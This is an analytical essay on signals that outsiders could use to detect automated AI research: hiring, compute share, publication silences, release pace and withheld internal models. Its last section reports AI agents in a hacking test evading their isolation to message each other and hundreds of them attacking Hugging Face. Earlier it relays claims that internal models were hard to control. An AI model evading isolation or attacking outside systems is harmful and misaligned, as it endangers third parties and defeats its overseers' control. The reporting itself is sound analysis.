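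Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish these findings, because it sells AI to employers, who will pay more for it if they think it reduces the staff they need. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) relays a Guardian article in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing shortly before the company's expected share sale. The total headcount is more trustworthy than the managers' explanations, because it comes from the registration filing.

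Outsiders have less evidence about the other two leading developers, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page that tracks job advertisements, counted 749 open jobs across 33 OpenAI teams on August 21, 2026, which suggests the company was still growing. Alphabet's published headcount doesn't separate out Google DeepMind. In one week in mid-2026, the jobs site Zero G Talent added 38 OpenAI jobs, 23 Anthropic jobs and none at Google DeepMind. One week is too short to show that Google DeepMind had stopped hiring, and the site may have missed some of its advertisements.

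### What outsiders can count

| Source | What it shows | Delay | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job advertisements | Jobs the company wants to fill | Days | One advertisement may cover many hires, and old ones stay up |
| Professional profiles | Who has joined or left, and how senior they are | Weeks to months | People update them late and use vague job titles |
| Office leases | How much growth the company planned for | Often signed long before staff move in | The space also houses sales and administrative staff |
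| Company statements | Total headcount, and sometimes the mix | Months | The company chooses what to publish |

Job advertisements are the quickest source, but they measure openings rather than headcount. The oldest OpenAI advertisement on FirstIn's list, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. FirstIn suggests that such jobs have a very high bar, poor pay or no willing candidates. OpenAI may also be using a single advertisement to hire many people over time. When an advertisement disappears, FirstIn records the job as "filled or pulled", so its records don't distinguish a hire from a cancelled position.

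Outsiders can count a company's employees from profiles on sites such as LinkedIn, but the count lags when the company is growing quickly. Token Runner reports that Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If new employees updated their profiles three months late on average, an outsider's count at that growth rate would be about 24% too low. The investor Paul Kedrosky puts the median tenure of Anthropic employees at roughly nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026), so recent arrivals make up a large part of any count.

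Chan and colleagues recommend counting researchers separately from people who build products, and breaking the total down by team. Outsiders would find this difficult because OpenAI and Anthropic give many of their researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff".

Anthropic's history gives a rough measure of the delays. Its advertisements for juniors fell particularly sharply from December 2025. In January, staff in core technical teams began discussing lower demand for juniors, and by April engineering and research teams had made junior hiring a lower priority. The company published all this on October 16, so someone who had saved its advertisements every week could have noticed the change months earlier. Profiles would have shown a smaller change, because people hired earlier stay on the staff. The junior share fell by 18 percentage points among technical hires but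 by only 7 among technical staff.

### Computers' share of research spending

Even a company that doesn't dismiss anyone should see its capital share rise as agents take over work. Chan and colleagues calculate this share by dividing R&D compute spending by all R&D spending. If costs other than computers and people are left out, the formula is

capital share = compute spending / (compute spending + labour spending)

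Take a researcher who costs $4,000 a workday, or $1 million over a 250-day year. That is an assumption, but Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, reports that Anthropic's staff cost more than $100,000 each per month, which is about $4,800 a workday. For agent use, take OpenAI's August figures of $600 a day for the median researcher and $7,000 at the 90th percentile. The capital share for the median researcher is

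600 / (600 + 4,000) = 13%

and for the heavy user it is

7,000 / (7,000 + 4,000) = 64%

These percentages overstate what agents cost OpenAI because they use customer prices, and they greatly understate its total research spending because they leave out training and experiments. Epoch AI's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025, or $18,000 per researcher per workday, assuming 2,000 researchers. The table shows how much each correction matters.

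| Agent use per workday, at customer prices | Agents and salary only | If agents cost OpenAI half the customer price | Agents at customer prices, plus $18,000 of other research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0% | 0% | 82% |
| $600 | 13% | 7% | 82% |
| $7,000 | 64% | 47% | 86% |

When capital spending includes training and experiments, going from no agents to very heavy agent use raises the capital share by only about four percentage points. An ordinary change in the size of the next training run could easily hide that increase. Chan and colleagues note that the share can also rise because chips have become more expensive or the company wastes them. They suggest reading it alongside a breakdown of compute use, which would separate agents from training, but outsiders rarely have that breakdown.

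Outsiders can calculate a cruder version for Anthropic as a whole. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.152 billion on personnel, so compute and infrastructure made up 74% of the two combined. Personnel costs rose by 486% in a year, from about $540 million. If compute spending quadrupled over the same period, in line with Josh You's estimate, its share a year earlier was about 81%. The company-wide share therefore probably fell by around seven points during a year in which Anthropic handed much of its coding to AI.

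Most of that fall comes from stock-based compensation, which accounted for $1.9 billion of the rise in personnel costs. Anthropic attributes the increase to headcount growth, but its valuation also rose about fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026, and granting the same number of shares is recorded as a larger expense when each share is worth more. Without the extra $1.9 billion, the capital share would have risen to about 88%. An outsider could therefore report a rise or a fall from the same accounts, depending on how they treated stock-based compensation.

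### Hiring for agents instead of juniors

A more specific pattern would be a company hiring people to build and monitor agents while hiring fewer junior researchers. Some of Anthropic's job advertisements fit this. Zero G Talent found that several of the 23 new jobs were for internal developer tools, including one to combine automated code review, merging and release into a single system. A company would need such a system if its agents produced more code than its people could check, but also if its engineering staff were growing this quickly.

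A developer may also advertise monitoring jobs in response to a security incident. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused training and shifted resources towards safety after the summer's security incident. If OpenAI advertised more monitoring jobs that autumn, the incident would be the most likely cause. An observer could have taken those advertisements as a sign of faster research even though the company had just slowed its training.

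Junior hiring has also weakened at companies that don't develop AI. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that tighter budgets and AI tools had hurt new graduates most, while demand for experienced engineers was still rising. Fortune (2026) reports that the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory sees weaker hiring of young workers across the jobs most exposed to AI. According to TechInformed, however, McCrory and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff found no systematic rise in unemployment in those jobs and only tentative evidence of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25.

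AI probably explains part of this wider decline, but every software company can buy the same coding agents, so an AI developer that hires fewer juniors may just be doing what its customers do. A better test for outsiders would compare its junior hiring with that of software companies that use AI heavily but don't do AI research. A much steeper fall at the developer, concentrated in its research teams, would be harder to explain by coding tools alone.

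A change in total headcount should get a likelihood ratio of about 1, because accelerating research could raise or lower headcount. A fall in the share of junior staff might warrant a ratio of 1.1 to 1.3. It is fairly good evidence that AI is doing routine technical work, but that can happen without research getting much faster.

The pattern to watch for is a well-funded developer that stops hiring researchers at every level while its research compute keeps growing. People would then probably no longer be the bottleneck, and a ratio of 2 to 3 would be reasonable, though nobody has yet observed a case. By October 2026, Anthropic had moved away from junior technical hires but was still adding technical staff, so its researchers were apparently still worth paying for.

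## Fewer papers and code releases

A developer can keep all its researchers and still stop publishing their work. The best-known case of an outsider drawing conclusions from a lack of publications comes from nuclear physics. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. Two years later Flyorov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, searched foreign journals for new work on fission. According to Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He wrote to Stalin that both the Germans and the Western Allies must be working on a fission bomb, and that the Soviet Union should start its own program.

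The army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work (Scientific Russia, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*). The withheld papers did contain real discoveries. APS News (2024) describes how the American journal *Physical Review* eventually published its wartime papers on the discovery of plutonium.

### Why the inference worked

Physicists published fission results freely until 1940, so Flyorov knew what the journals normally contained. Then the fission papers stopped almost at once. The war gave physicists other reasons to publish less, since many had left for radar and other military work, but that would have reduced the number of papers in every subject. Instead, the journals kept coming out with only the nuclear papers missing. Flyorov also knew the field well enough to rule out the possibility that fission had run out of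 interesting questions.

Even then, he could not tell from the silence how far anyone had got. He suspected Germany as much as the Western Allies, but Germany never came close to building a bomb.

AI research used to be about as open as physics had been. Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances* reports that for a decade big technology companies lured academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing. But AI developers have gradually become secretive over several years, and they have an obvious commercial reason for secrecy.

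### What the counts show

The most useful count is in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), which covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025. The researchers searched OpenAlex, a public database of research, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". OpenAlex contains no Anthropic papers and omits work that companies publish only on their own websites, so the researchers gathered Anthropic's and OpenAI's papers from the companies' websites. They divided credit for each paper by its authors' employers, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

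Some evidence suggests that both companies and universities published less in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep decline at Google DeepMind. The size of any decline is uncertain because the totals depend heavily on how people count publications.

| Source | Period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020–March 2025 | Generative AI papers, with credit split among authors | Google DeepMind 969, Microsoft 369, Meta 64, OpenAI 64, Anthropic 62 |
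| ETO | 2019–2024 | Articles on large language models with at least one author at the company | Microsoft 1,418, Meta 501 |
| *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) | 2015–2025 | OpenAI's publications and web articles | 180 publications, 424 web articles |

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University credits Microsoft with nearly four times as many papers as Strauss and colleagues do, and Meta with nearly eight times as many. Splitting the credit accounts for some of the gap. Strauss and colleagues also didn't collect papers from Meta's own website, and their data lack the full version of an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations. With errors this large, readers could easily mistake a change in a database's coverage for a change in what a company publishes.

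Counting only papers also misses OpenAI's 424 web articles. A company that moves its results from papers to blog posts may reveal just as much, or it may leave out details that other researchers need to repeat the work.

An analyst also has to allow for the growth of the field. Five leading AI conferences published 1,206 papers in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). A company that published the same number every year would have lost nine-tenths of its share, even if it withheld no more than before. Companies as a whole seem to have kept up in recent years. The evidence comes from a study of arXiv, a free site where researchers post papers before peer review. The Prompt Index's summary of the study, *The ChatGPT Effect on AI Research Networks*, reports that arXiv's AI category had 729 papers written entirely by industry authors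 in 2021 and 2,594 in 2025. That is about 6% of the category in both years, though more than a third of the category's 2025 papers had no known affiliation. If the leading developers are publishing less, they have cut back while the rest of the industry kept publishing.

### Secrecy came before automation

Commercial rivalry fits the timing of a fall in papers between 2023 and 2024 much better than research automation does. Automation can't explain the fall because AI was writing very little code then, even at Anthropic.

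When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. By February 2024, Semafor reported, top AI firms were asking employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing. Semafor blamed the commercial race that followed ChatGPT's release.

Google DeepMind's restrictions are the best documented. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company was holding "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months before release, and that researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*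 (2025) quotes the Financial Times article at length, including a researcher who could not imagine the company now publishing its 2017 transformer work, which introduced the design behind nearly all current language models.

Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relays claims that DeepMind blocked work showing its own models performing worse and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. Blocking such work would have had little to do with protecting discoveries. Strauss and colleagues suggest that DeepMind also published fewer papers because it was turning from a pure research lab into the home of a product, Gemini.

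*A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, by Huang and Weinberg, reported that Meta had added a stage of internal review before its research lab, FAIR, could publish. Meta also cut 600 AI jobs, mostly at FAIR, according to EMARKETER's *Meta slashes AI research team to fast-track product rollouts*. It would not be surprising if Meta published fewer papers after the cuts, since it had dismissed many of the people who wrote them.

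### Code and weights

Companies can also release code or a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), which let anyone run the model. These releases have become more common and less informative. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the number of open-weight models, and of organizations making them, has grown faster than the closed equivalents. But *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Those percentages are shares of downloads, so they partly reflect changes in which models users prefer. Still, a developer can release more models while revealing less about how it made them.

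A single developer releases model weights too rarely to show a trend. OpenAI released the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and its next open language models, gpt-oss, in 2025, so another six-year gap would look normal. Code releases are plentiful. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* puts the number of AI projects on GitHub at 5.58 million in 2025, but a count like that mostly measures how popular AI has become.

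### AI also makes papers cheaper to write

Automation could also increase the number of papers, because AI helps with the analysis, the code and the writing. This has happened at arXiv. Submissions roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and roughly doubled again in the next two, to 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those last two years, according to Avasthi (2026).

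Many of the extra papers contain little. arXiv describes "thin papers of narrow scope" and single studies split into several articles (Gault, 2026). On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month and three active submissions at a time, which it called a stopgap. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

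October's record came largely from the month's extra day, as submissions per day rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Doubling in two years takes growth of about 3% a month, so the cap may have slowed submissions a little, though one month is too short to tell. The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to the co-authors, and an astronomy blogger (telescoper, 2026) expects large groups to get around it by taking turns submitting.

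An observer who counts an AI developer's papers can miss that it has stopped publishing on one subject, because AI can help its staff write more papers on others. Suppose a company publishes 100 papers a year, 30 on how it trains its models and 70 on other subjects. If it stops publishing the 30 while AI helps its staff write twice as many of the rest, the total rises to 140. These numbers are invented, but the same thing could happen on a smaller scale at any developer whose researchers write papers with AI.

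arXiv's own rules can produce the opposite error. In late 2025 it stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless they had already passed peer review, and in May 2026 it announced one-year bans for people who submit AI slop. A company's count could fall after either change with no change in its research.

### Silence on one subject

Flyorov noticed that one subject was missing from physics papers, and a similar test is more promising for AI than counting all papers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, has shown how to follow single subjects by grouping papers into clusters and checking whether results on standard tests are also improving. It tried this on three subjects, including speaker recognition and image synthesis. Between 2010 and 2017, a US intelligence program called FUSE searched papers and patents for emerging technologies. An analyst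 applying Flyorov's test to AI would look for clusters where one developer has stopped publishing while universities and rivals continue.

Google DeepMind's embargo would trigger this test because it covers only "strategic" work. Almost any commercially valuable discovery would also trigger it, whether people or AI agents made it.

Developers still publish about automation itself. The accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 give outsiders something like the baseline Flyorov had. If OpenAI stopped updating its figures on agent use just as they were rising fastest, outsiders could easily date the change. The cause might still be innocent, such as lawyers limiting what staff may publish before a share sale.

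Individual authors can go quiet too. An analyst could list people who used to publish regularly on a subject, then check their professional profiles to see whether they still work at the company. If papers come out at random times,

chance of seeing no papers = e^(−number expected)

An author who averages two papers a year has a 37% chance of publishing nothing in six months, so one person's silence means little. The chance that ten such authors, publishing independently, are all silent for that long is about 1 in 22,000. But researchers usually publish in teams, and if the ten work as two teams that each produce two papers a year, the chance rises to about 14%. People also stop publishing when they become managers or move to product work, which has happened often as AI companies have grown.

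A company can also publish a paper without its methods. This sign is mostly no longer available to outsiders, because they can't see a change when a company already withholds the information. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, model size, dataset size or training time for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Redactions, such as those in METR's report on Anthropic, at least show where something is missing.

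### How late a silence appears

A paper takes weeks or months to write, and the company must then approve it. At Google DeepMind, a strategic paper may wait another six months. arXiv's moderators can add days or weeks, according to Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council. Finished papers keep coming out of this queue after a company decides to keep new work secret, so outsiders need even longer to notice the drop in publications than the company needs to publish a discovery.

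Suppose a developer normally publishes one paper a month on a subject, and each takes two months to write and six months to clear the embargo. On July 1 it decides to keep all new results secret. The last of the older papers appears around the end of February. At the normal rate, one month without a paper would happen by chance 37% of the time, but three in a row only 5% of the time, so a careful observer would wait until the end of May, eleven months after the decision. In the slower of Forethought's two examples, software capacity doubles five times in the first ten months. If the company also held back the papers already in the queue, the observer could notice by the end of September, which would still be too late to catch the first doublings.

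A fall in a developer's total papers is very weak evidence of automation, with a likelihood ratio between about 1 and 1.1. Companies were already publishing less when AI wrote very little of their code, and automation might raise the total as easily as lower it. If a developer suddenly stops publishing on one important subject while the same researchers still work there and universities keep publishing on it, the ratio might be 1.5 to 2. Both estimates are judgments, and no confirmed case supports the higher one. It can't go much above 2, because a company would also stop publishing to protect a valuable discovery made by humans.

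## Release schedules, withheld models and capability that outruns compute

A developer loses little by withholding a paper, but it has to release models to earn money from them. Each release gives outsiders a date and a product they can test. If automation is speeding up research, the models should eventually improve faster, so releases are a more direct sign of research speed than electricity use or hiring.

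### Faster, larger or fewer releases

Suppose a company releases a model every three months, and each scores 4 points higher than the last on some test. If its research doubles in speed, it could release a 4-point improvement every six weeks, or an 8-point improvement every three months. It could also keep its best models for its own researchers and release fewer of them. The number of releases is therefore a poor measure by itself, and outsiders need to calculate

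pace = improvement between releases / time between releases

Even this can miss an acceleration if the company holds finished models back for longer and longer. The pace the public sees is

public pace = internal pace × (1 − growth in the holding time per unit of time)

Suppose a developer's internal research doubles in pace while the time it holds models before release grows from one month to seven over the course of a year. The models released that year cover only six months of internal work, but because that work went twice as fast, the public sees a normal year of progress.

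### What the release dates show

The table lists the main models that the three leading developers released between late February 2025 and mid-April 2026. It leaves out smaller versions.

| Developer | Main releases | Average gap, 2025 releases | Average gap, 2026 releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Feb 24), Opus 4 (May 22), Opus 4.1 (Aug 5), Sonnet 4.5 (Sept 29), Opus 4.5 (Nov 24), Opus 4.6 (Feb 5), Opus 4.7 (Apr 16) | 68 days | 72 days |
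| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 (Feb 27), o3 (Apr 16), GPT-5 (Aug 7), GPT-5.1 (Nov 12), GPT-5.2 (Dec 11), GPT-5.3-Codex (Feb 5), GPT-5.4 (Mar 5) | 72 days | 42 days |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Mar 25), Gemini 3 Pro (Nov 18), Gemini 3.1 Pro (Feb 19) | 238 days | 93 days |

Across all three companies, the average gap between releases fell from 89 days to 64. This is weak evidence of a faster pace because there are only 14 gaps. If releases came at random at a constant rate, a drop at least this large would happen about 30% of the time. Anthropic, which has published the most evidence of automation, did not speed up by this measure.

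OpenAI's burst of releases in early 2026 may not have lasted either. By September 16 it had released at least three more main models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. If there were no others, it averaged one every 65 days, close to its 2025 pace. Companies also bring releases forward to answer a rival, or split one large improvement into several smaller releases. A faster schedule should therefore get a likelihood ratio of only about 1 to 1.1 as evidence of automated research.

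Product updates may be a little more informative about engineering. OpenAI develops its Codex coding tool in public, so outsiders can examine the code that contributors add. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, the share of working days on which contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. This suggests that AI is helping OpenAI build Codex, which is different from discovering better ways to train models.

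### An acceleration that began before automation

Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, because the record gets updated more often. To avoid this, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) draws a line between each record-setting model and the next, so that every day counts equally however many models come out. It then fits eight curves to past scores, from a straight line to one that shoots up to infinity, and checks which best predicts held-back later scores.

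Progress had clearly accelerated on three of four measures. Two straight lines usually fitted the data best, one for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the fourth, where models get only five attempts at a coding task and no outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

The timing of the acceleration doesn't fit automated research as the cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, when the pace of improvement on its main index, which combines many tests into one score, rose by 90%. AI was writing very little of the leading developers' code at that time. The pace rose because people had found a better way to train models. An outsider who treated any acceleration as a sign of automation would have reported automation well over a year too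 early.

Epoch also warns that the three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies can easily train models in those subjects because they can check answers automatically, so other abilities may not have sped up as much.

Testing also takes time. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (judged by how long a human expert needs) that the model completes half the time. A measurement takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, but METR published its figure for Gemini 3 Pro 77 days after the release and its figure for Anthropic's Mythos Preview 31 days after the announcement. METR also cautions that results above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Rapid progress makes this shortage worse for outside testers. The problem persisted in November 2026, when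 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that newer public models were becoming harder to measure.

### Models that stay inside the company

Every developer has some unreleased models, if only because testing takes months. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. An unreleased model is therefore not evidence of automation, but a growing gap between a developer's best internal model and its best public one might be.

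The strongest evidence of a gap between public and unreleased models comes from *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies told Axios that both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

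Both companies' replies were consistent with slower releases. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even at a cost, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. It also said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but Mills did not survey the staff, and people who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. None of the sources measured the gap in months or test scores.

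For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. But in the detailed results, only 20 people gave a clear answer. Ten of them expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or on government action.

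The most common argument for keeping models internal, raised in 12 interviews, was that selling a model that is good at AI research would help competitors catch up. In 10 interviews, people pointed out that chips serving customers can't also do research. One participant guessed that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries. A third argument was that rivals could distill a released model by training their own models on its answers. A company can avoid this by distilling its best model itself and selling only the cheaper copy. Outsiders would then see a steady series of decent products but couldn't tell how good the original was.

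The main argument against expecting developers to withhold models was financial. A startup founder told the interviewers that developers need to raise billions of dollars every year and have to show investors growing revenue, which makes it expensive to hold a model back. Others expected governments to step in, or thought customers would find valuable uses for the models that the developer would not think of.

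The interviews record what people expected in 2025, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part. They are most useful for interpreting the Axios report. If a company withholds a model to protect its lead in research, that is fairly good evidence that the model is valuable for research. Withholding it because nobody can control it is weaker evidence about research speed, although a model that is hard to control may also be a very capable researcher. Because the two cases look the same from outside, a credible report of a widening gap might get a likelihood ratio of 1.2 to 1.5.

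### Subtracting compute from capability

When a company does release a model, outsiders can try to work out how much of the improvement came from better software. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* measures software progress by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. The calculation is called the residual method, because software gets the credit for whatever growth in compute can't explain:

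software gain = compute the old software would have needed / compute the new model actually used

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2025 with 10^25 operations (single calculations) and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10^25. Matching the 2026 model with 2025 software would have taken 10^26 operations, ten times the original compute. The company used only three times as much, so software must have contributed the remaining factor of 3.3.

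This overstates what software could do on a fixed stock of chips, because some methods work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson suggests a second test, training the company's 2026 software on the 2025 amount of compute. In his example, the old software would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the resulting model, so the gain is only 2.5-fold. He thinks the bias is small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. Outsiders can't run the second test because they don't have the software.

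They also need to know how fast software normally improves, and estimates of that vary widely.

| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | First stage of training, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Overall gains in algorithmic efficiency | About 6-fold |
| MIRI, 2025 | Cheapest model to reach a given level, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

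The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by Ho and colleagues. The highest estimate, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), uses a slightly different measure, tracking the models that reach an existing level of capability with the least compute. Copying a known result is probably easier than achieving it first, so sixfold is the more suitable baseline for the leading developers.

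### How wrong the compute estimates are

Compute is often the least certain number in the calculation. Leading developers rarely publish it, so analysts estimate it from spending, chips and the length of training. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

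This need not spoil the residual method. If analysts overestimate every model's compute threefold, the error cancels out when they calculate growth from one model to the next. It does not cancel out if it grows between models. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling every year, by You's estimate, but much of that money goes to experiments and serving customers, so the compute used in its training runs may not have grown as fast. Suppose capability improves by as much as 24 times more compute would have allowed. An analyst who assumes training compute grew fourfold will credit software with a sixfold gain. If training compute only doubled, the real software gain was twelvefold, and the analyst has missed a large acceleration.

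Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models, so it could exclude the most important ones. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5, which are among Anthropic's strongest models, could all have used more than 10^26 operations without contradicting the statement.

Kaplan also published Anthropic's trend in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki had published a similar trend in November. Loss is a cleaner measure than test scores because companies can't easily game it. However, it leaves out reinforcement learning, which makes models much better at coding and research, so a company could make rapid progress that way without any change in its loss curve.

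The compute a model uses to answer creates a similar problem. A model that thinks for longer gets better results without more training, and the residual method would count the improvement as software progress. According to Epoch AI, developers began using more compute for answers at about the same time as they introduced reasoning models, so their effects are hard to separate.

### How long a doubling would take to show

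Suppose software normally becomes six times as efficient each year and automation then doubles the rate of progress. The yearly gain becomes 6 × 6, or 36-fold, because a year now contains two years' worth of improvements. After t years, software is ahead of the old trend by a factor of

36^t / 6^t = 6^t

If outsiders know the growth in compute only to within a factor of three, they can't distinguish this excess from an error in their compute estimate until 6^t reaches 3. That takes ln 3 / ln 6 = 0.61 years, or just over seven months. By then the software is nine times as efficient as it was at the start, compared with three times on the old trend.

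| Error in compute growth | Progress 1.5 times as fast | Progress twice as fast | Progress three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 1.5 | 5 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| Factor of 2 | 9 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| Factor of 3 | 15 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| Factor of 10 | 31 months | 15 months | 8 months |

These times are optimistic because they assume that outsiders know the normal rate exactly and that the company releases a model at just the right moment. If the normal rate were threefold a year, a doubling would take twelve months to stand out instead of seven. If the company releases a model about every two months and outside testing takes another month, detection could take up to three months longer. In the faster of Forethought's two examples, the entire explosion takes 81 days.

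The table also shows that if developers published their training compute to within a factor of 1.5, outsiders could detect a doubling in about three months, at least in released models. An excess would justify a likelihood ratio of 2 to 3 if it persisted across several models and developers' usual explanations, such as a new training method, didn't account for it. The ratio can't go much higher, because the acceleration of 2024 would also have produced an excess across several models.

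### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

The clearest recent jump in capability came on April 7, 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public. Opus 4.6 had come out only two months earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview plots the company's models on an internal version of Epoch's index. Earlier models had improved steadily for years, and Mythos Preview was well above their trend line.

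How far the pace rose above the earlier trend depends on where the new trend begins. If it begins with Opus 4.5, the pace rose 1.9-fold, from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. If it begins with Opus 4.6, the pace rose 4.3-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year. Two months at 4.3 times the old pace equal more than eight months of ordinary progress, which is how some outsiders described the jump. But the 4.3-fold estimate is based on only two models. The scores on Anthropic's chart suggest a rise of about 8 points, which would previously have taken six months.

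Anthropic interviewed the staff responsible for the jump and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. To an outsider, the jump looked like what automated research would produce. Anthropic admitted that its conclusion about the staff was the evidence it could least support in public, because the details would help competitors, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

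Anthropic had an interest in that answer, since a finding that AI was greatly accelerating its research could have triggered stricter obligations under its own safety policy. But the explanation is plausible because much of the work on Mythos Preview must have happened before the model existed, when researchers had only weaker AI assistants. A larger training run could also have produced some of the jump, but outsiders can't estimate how much because Anthropic has not published the model's compute.

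Mythos Preview might still have sped up the research that came after it. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, but the company judged that overall progress would double only if the gain were roughly ten times larger. Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he questioned what the fourfold figure meant and wrote that, if true, it would radically shorten his forecasts.

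Later public models did not continue the jump. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was back on the old trend. At 67.4 points a year, the best score would have risen by another 30 points by mid-September. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's public index at that time with 166, 12 points above Gemini 3 Pro's score ten months earlier. That is about 14.5 points a year, close to the pace Anthropic had measured before Mythos Preview. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on internal models, put the pace at about twice the earlier rate.

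## Incidents and published results that reveal unreleased models

Outsiders sometimes learn about a model that a company never released, either because the model's agents do something to another organization's computers or because the company announces what the model achieved. Both happened several times in the second half of 2026.

### What the Hugging Face break-in disclosed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was testing them on a set of hacking problems. In a July 21 post quoted by Cyber Daily, OpenAI took responsibility and said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published five weeks later, describes the more capable model as an internal-only research model, although "pre-release" had suggested a coming product. It was one of several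 models that OpenAI had started training in May and June with no plan to release them, so following the company's release dates would not have revealed that they existed.

The most useful numbers came from outside investigators. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for this one test. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's report left out the number of attackers, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). If the test used at least 20,000 agents, the attackers were at most about 3.5% of them.

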